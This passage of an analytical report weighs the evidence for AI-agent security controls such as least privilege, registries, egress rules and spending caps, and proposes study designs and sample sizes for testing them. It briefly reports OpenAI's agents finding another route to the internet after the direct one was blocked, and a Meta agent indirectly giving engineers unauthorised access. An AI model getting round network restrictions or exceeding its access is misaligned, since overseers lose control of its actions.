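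Such figures can vary widely between surveys. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) was published in the same month, with a different sponsor, the security company Zenity. It reported that 47% of organisations had an agent incident in the past year. The gap is probably due to the wording and who answered, since agents are unlikely to have become so much safer between the two surveys.

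Neither figure can show whether controls work, because each covers all respondents together. Separate figures for organisations with and without a registry wouldn't show this either, because an organisation may build its registry after an incident. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, most organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's, so many respondents may also not know whether an agent was involved in an incident.

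### The Teleport comparison

Only one 2026 study seems to compare organisations with and without one of the four controls. It is a survey of 205 security and platform leaders by Teleport (2026), a security vendor that sells access-control products. Among organisations whose AI had more access than it needed, 76% had incidents, compared with 17% of those that enforced least privilege. Teleport presents the difference as an effect of least privilege, which it says "decreases incident rates by 4.5x".

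Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The overall incident rate was 59%, according to ohsem.me, a website that carries the survey's main findings. If every organisation fell into one of the two groups, that rate implies that about 146 had excessive access and 59 had least privilege. The 95% range for the ratio would then be about 2.5 to 8.

However, the number of agents could explain Teleport's result. Suppose every agent has a 1.85% chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever its permissions. An organisation with 10 agents then has a 17% chance of at least one incident, and one with 77 agents has a 76% chance. If companies that use more agents also tend to give them broader access, Teleport would have found this result even if permissions made no difference.

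Another result from the same survey suggests that something like this is happening. In Teleport's *2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had incidents, compared with 33% of the rest. Confidence itself is unlikely to cause incidents. Confident organisations probably run more AI or watch it more closely, and either could also explain part of the gap in incidents between broad and narrow access.

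The survey's definitions are also loose. The overall figure of 59% includes organisations that only suspected an incident, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, the survey covered compliance automation and machine-to-machine communication as well as agents. Managers whose AI has just caused an incident are also more likely to describe its access as excessive. Least privilege may well reduce incidents, but this survey can't show by how much.

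A widely reported IBM figure is weaker evidence still. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. But roughly 60% of all organisations in the study had no such controls, so the 92% should be compared with that figure. Even this comparison is doubtful, because having "proper" controls is a stricter standard than having any, and investigators can easily call a control inadequate after it has failed. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) explains that all 602 organisations in the study had suffered some kind of data breach, so the study can't show how common good controls are among organisations that had not.

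### What insurers' claims show

Ordinary computer security has better data, because insurers know which of their customers made claims. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the chance of a claim among companies without the control by the chance among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means companies without the control were twice as likely to have a claim.

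| Control | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software enforces secure settings and reapplies them | 5.58 |
| Central management of administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 |
| Installing fixes for high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| A second login step for all remote access | 1.25 |
| A second login step for all administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| A second login step for remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data | 1.44 |

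Marsh McLennan analyzed each control separately and warns against multiplying the ratios. A company that enforces secure settings probably also installs fixes quickly and trains its staff, so each ratio includes some of the benefit of the other controls. The largest ratio, for enforcing secure settings, also depends on a small, unusual group. About 96% of companies enforced their settings, so a sample of 1,000 would include only about 40 that did not, and those probably had other weaknesses.

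If the ratio of 0.85 measured the effect of the control, a second login step for administrators would make claims more likely. A better explanation is that the companies with this control differed from the others, perhaps because attackers targeted them more often. Differences between companies might also explain the ratio of 5.58.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies from industry and universities, reports that organisations requiring a second login step paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware attacks, compared with 81% for the others. A login step can't help a company recover its files after an attack, so the difference is probably because companies that have one are better prepared in general, for instance with working backups.

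### Companies that add controls after an attack

Attacks also lead companies to buy controls, which can make a useful control look harmful. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. In 2018, the two groups had almost the same security products. By 2022, the attacked organisations had an average of 1.91 of four core product types, up from 1.31, while the others had stayed at about 1.4. A survey taken only in 2022 would have found more controls among the victims.

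Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to remove this distortion in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023). Their data came from an official survey of Israeli companies that covered 20 security measures and incidents in the past year. In a simple comparison of 993 companies, each additional measure was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident, after adjusting for size, industry and similar differences.

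They then used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how many measures a company has but is otherwise unrelated to its incidents. The variable was whether the company said it had fully implemented government security guidance from 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. With this method, each additional measure lowered the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For large companies with high revenue that sold online and used cloud services, adopting six basic measures cut the estimated chance from 80% to 42%.

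This effect is large but uncertain. The p-value was 0.09, and the 95% range for the six measures runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5. The method also assumes that following the guidance reduced incidents only through the measures in the survey. Gandal and colleagues treat following the guidance as a sign of a vigilant company, but such a company probably does other useful things, such as responding faster to warnings. The estimate would then include the effect of those things as well. On the other hand, some companies may have followed the guidance because of an attack, and Gandal and colleagues think this makes their estimate conservative.

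Even this study measured attacks rather than harm. The survey counted any attack a company had to handle, including failed attempts. Gandal and colleagues couldn't study damage because only about a tenth of the companies with incidents reported any.

### How well a control is run

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one. A second login step reduced the risk to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, but companies that adopted it had only a modest advantage in Marsh McLennan's claims data. Some companies may have applied it to only some accounts, and large companies may face more capable attackers.

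Later claims data also suggest that coverage matters. In Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), each 25-point increase in the share of computers with software that detects attacks went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. A rehearsal can't block an attack, so these companies may have had better habits generally, or their staff may have fixed weaknesses they found during rehearsals.

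None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. Most industry studies had no independent peer review, and some vendors evaluated their own products. Researchers also tend to study what they can see from outside a company, such as an outdated web server, so internal permissions get less attention. The review found only two studies of access management in general.

### How far the results transfer to agents

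The results apply best to data permissions. Limiting administrator rights on an employee's computer reduces what an attacker who takes it over can do, and limiting an agent's credential does the same when someone hijacks the agent. The ratio of 2.92 is therefore evidence that limiting data permissions reduces harm, but not a reliable estimate of how much. Managing rights on a laptop is also simpler than deciding which customer's order an agent needs to see.

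There is little evidence about registries to transfer to AI agents. The review reports no separate result for asset inventories, and only 3.7% of companies in the data that Hajizada and colleagues used had products for managing them. But the strongest ratio in the 2023 claims data supports one practice that depends on a registry, in which software compares each agent's settings with its registry entry and corrects any difference.

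There is just as little evidence on outbound restrictions. The studies of network settings mostly concern ways into a company, such as open ports, and email filtering usually checks incoming messages. Only 5.0% of companies had products to prevent data loss, and the review gives no result for those products.

Volume budgets also have almost no field evidence behind them, but such evidence is less necessary for them. No trial is needed to show that an agent can't pay out more than €500 a day if the refund service correctly enforces that limit. Field data would still be needed to show how often the limit prevents a real loss, how often it delays legitimate refunds, and whether staff leave it switched on.

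Agents also cause harm that these studies don't count. Gandal and colleagues included only incidents with a malicious attacker, so their data would not include the mistaken refunds after the courier strike. It would also leave out a March 2026 case described in *Governing at Machine Speed*, in which an AI agent at Meta posted unsolicited advice on an internal forum and indirectly gave engineers access to systems they weren't authorised to see. The security studies are therefore more relevant to prompt injection than to ordinary mistakes.

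### Harm without a common unit

If one control saves a shop €20,000 in mistaken refunds and another prevents the leak of 38 home addresses, there is no agreed way to decide which did more good. Converting both to money could understate the harm from a leak, because the shop would lose little if someone used a leaked address to find a former partner. Researchers should report money, people affected and hours of disruption separately, and ask customers as well as managers about the harm.

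Counting incidents avoids the conversion but treats a trivial error and a disaster as equal. If a thousand incidents cost €100 each and one costs €1 million, a control that prevents half of the small ones cuts the number of incidents by about 50% but the total loss by only 4.5%. Another control that prevents only the large one removes 91% of the loss but hardly changes the count. Most studies would end before the large incident happened, so their results would favour the first control.

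### Counting agents and recorded incidents

An incident rate also needs a denominator. If one company counts its support agent once and another counts each of its 400 sub-agents, the second will appear far safer. Incidents per 1,000 refunds or emails would compare similar agents more fairly, but would not help compare a support agent with one that writes software.

The amount of harm can depend more on exposure than on any control. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of web-hosting companies in which the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. If researchers studying AI agents don't record how much work each company gives them, they could easily conclude that a company's agents are safe when the company just uses them less.

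A registry can also distort measurements of harm, because it makes incidents easier to recognise. Suppose a company's agents cause ten incidents a year, and staff trace three of them to an agent. After the company builds a registry, incidents fall to eight a year, but staff trace six of them. Recorded incidents have doubled, even though actual incidents have fallen by a fifth. To avoid this, researchers need data that don't depend on the registry, such as customers' complaints or disputed payments.

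*The CASE Framework* (2026) sets out a careful procedure for classifying agent incidents by the kind of safeguard that would have prevented them, such as better agent design or monitoring. It uses only published cases with a detailed account of what went wrong, so, like other incident collections, it can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

### How large a study would have to be

Suppose agents cause one serious incident per 1,000 agent-months, where an agent-month is one agent running for one month, and a control halves that rate. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups with incident rates λ₁ and λ₂, the number of agent-months that each group needs is approximately

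*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × 0.0015 / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000.

Researchers would expect about 47 incidents in the group without the control and 24 in the group with it. The shop has only one agent, so it would need about 3,900 years to collect as much data as one group. A single year without an incident is almost no evidence that the control works, since the chance of such a year is 98.8% without the control and 99.4% with it.

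Detecting a smaller effect takes many more agent-months. If the control lowers the rate by a fifth instead of a half, each group needs about 353,000.

The formula treats incidents as independent, but agents in the same company share staff, suppliers and mistakes. Suppose each company contributes 100 agents for a year. If all companies had the same underlying risk, the study would need about 40 companies in each group. It would need about 50 if companies' risks typically differed from the average by 50%, and about 80 if they typically differed by 100%. Adding more agents from the same few companies would not make up for these differences.

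### A study with staggered introduction

A helpdesk supplier that runs support agents for thousands of shops could do such a study to test whether an egress rule reduces the number of emails that reveal customers' details to the wrong person. Every shop would eventually get the rule.

1. For the first three months, every shop has full logging, with the egress rule in audit-only mode. Incidents that were previously invisible therefore come to light before the comparison begins.
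2. The supplier divides the shops into four groups at random. Every three months, it switches on enforcement for another group, until all four have it for the last three months.
3. Reviewers look for wrongly sent emails in customers' complaints and in a random sample of sent mail. They don't know whether the rule was on.
4. Analysts compare shops with and without enforcement in the same months, because a Christmas rush or a new model could change the incident rate for everyone.

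The random order matters because shops that volunteer for early enforcement might be the most careful ones, or ones that had just had a leak. The staggered design needs more agents than a simple comparison because no shop has enforcement in the first three months and every shop has it in the last three, so neither period allows a direct comparison. With four equal groups, the study needs about 188,000 agent-months, roughly twice as many as a simple comparison. That is 12,500 shops with one agent each for 15 months, which is realistic only for a very large supplier or several suppliers working together.

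Reviewers can get an answer sooner from audit-only mode by checking which of the logged emails were real leaks. If the rule would have caught 40 of 50 known leaks, it looks useful long before incident rates differ measurably. But the log doesn't show what an agent would do after a refusal. OpenAI's agents found another route to the internet when the direct one was closed, so the supplier still needs the comparison with enforcement switched on.

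The supplier is also ethically obliged to step in if it sees a serious leak in audit-only mode. Stepping in makes the unprotected shops safer, which makes the rule look less beneficial than it is. The supplier should decide beforehand which leaks require immediate action and which results would justify giving every shop the rule early.

The same design would work for data permissions and activity limits, provided the supplier also counted legitimate lookups that were refused and legitimate refunds that were delayed. A registry is harder to test because its benefit may come from faster responses rather than fewer incidents. Researchers could measure how long staff take to stop an agent after a staged alert.

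### Measures that change sooner

Studies need large samples because serious incidents are rare. If an event happens 100 times per 1,000 agent-months, detecting a fall to 50 takes only about 470 agent-months in each group. Organisations can therefore learn much sooner by measuring common events that are plausibly connected to harm.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
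| Unused permissions | The share of an agent's permissions that it has not used for 90 days | Some permissions matter only in rare cases, such as a product recall |
| Time to revoke access | In an unannounced drill, the time from the order to the last request that succeeds | A drill on one key may miss others |
| Unregistered agents | The share of agents found in a surprise search that have no registry entry | The search may miss the same agents as the registry |
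| Forbidden actions blocked | The share of test actions, such as a €60 refund, that the software refuses | Staff may test only the rules they know work |
| Legitimate actions refused | The share of refusals that a reviewer would have allowed | Customers who give up may never appear in the records |

The logs need enough detail to support these measures. Sure proposes that the record of each lookup include at least the query, who made it, the decision and its reason, and the source and version the agent read. If such records show that an agent has used 12 of its 40 permissions, 70% are unused.

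A better score doesn't guarantee less harm. A team could remove 27 harmless permissions and keep the one that opens the whole customer list. Managers with a target to meet may also improve the score without reducing risk, for example by having an agent use every permission once a quarter so that none counts as unused. Researchers would need to follow organisations for several years to find out which measures predict fewer or smaller losses.

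Time to revoke access has the clearest connection to harm, because it is part of *T* in the bound on losses. If a faulty agent can issue ten €50 refunds a minute and has no daily cap, cutting the time to revoke its key from an hour to five minutes lowers the largest possible loss by €27,500. Revoking access also appears to be a common weakness, since only 19% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey were highly confident that they fully retire their agents.
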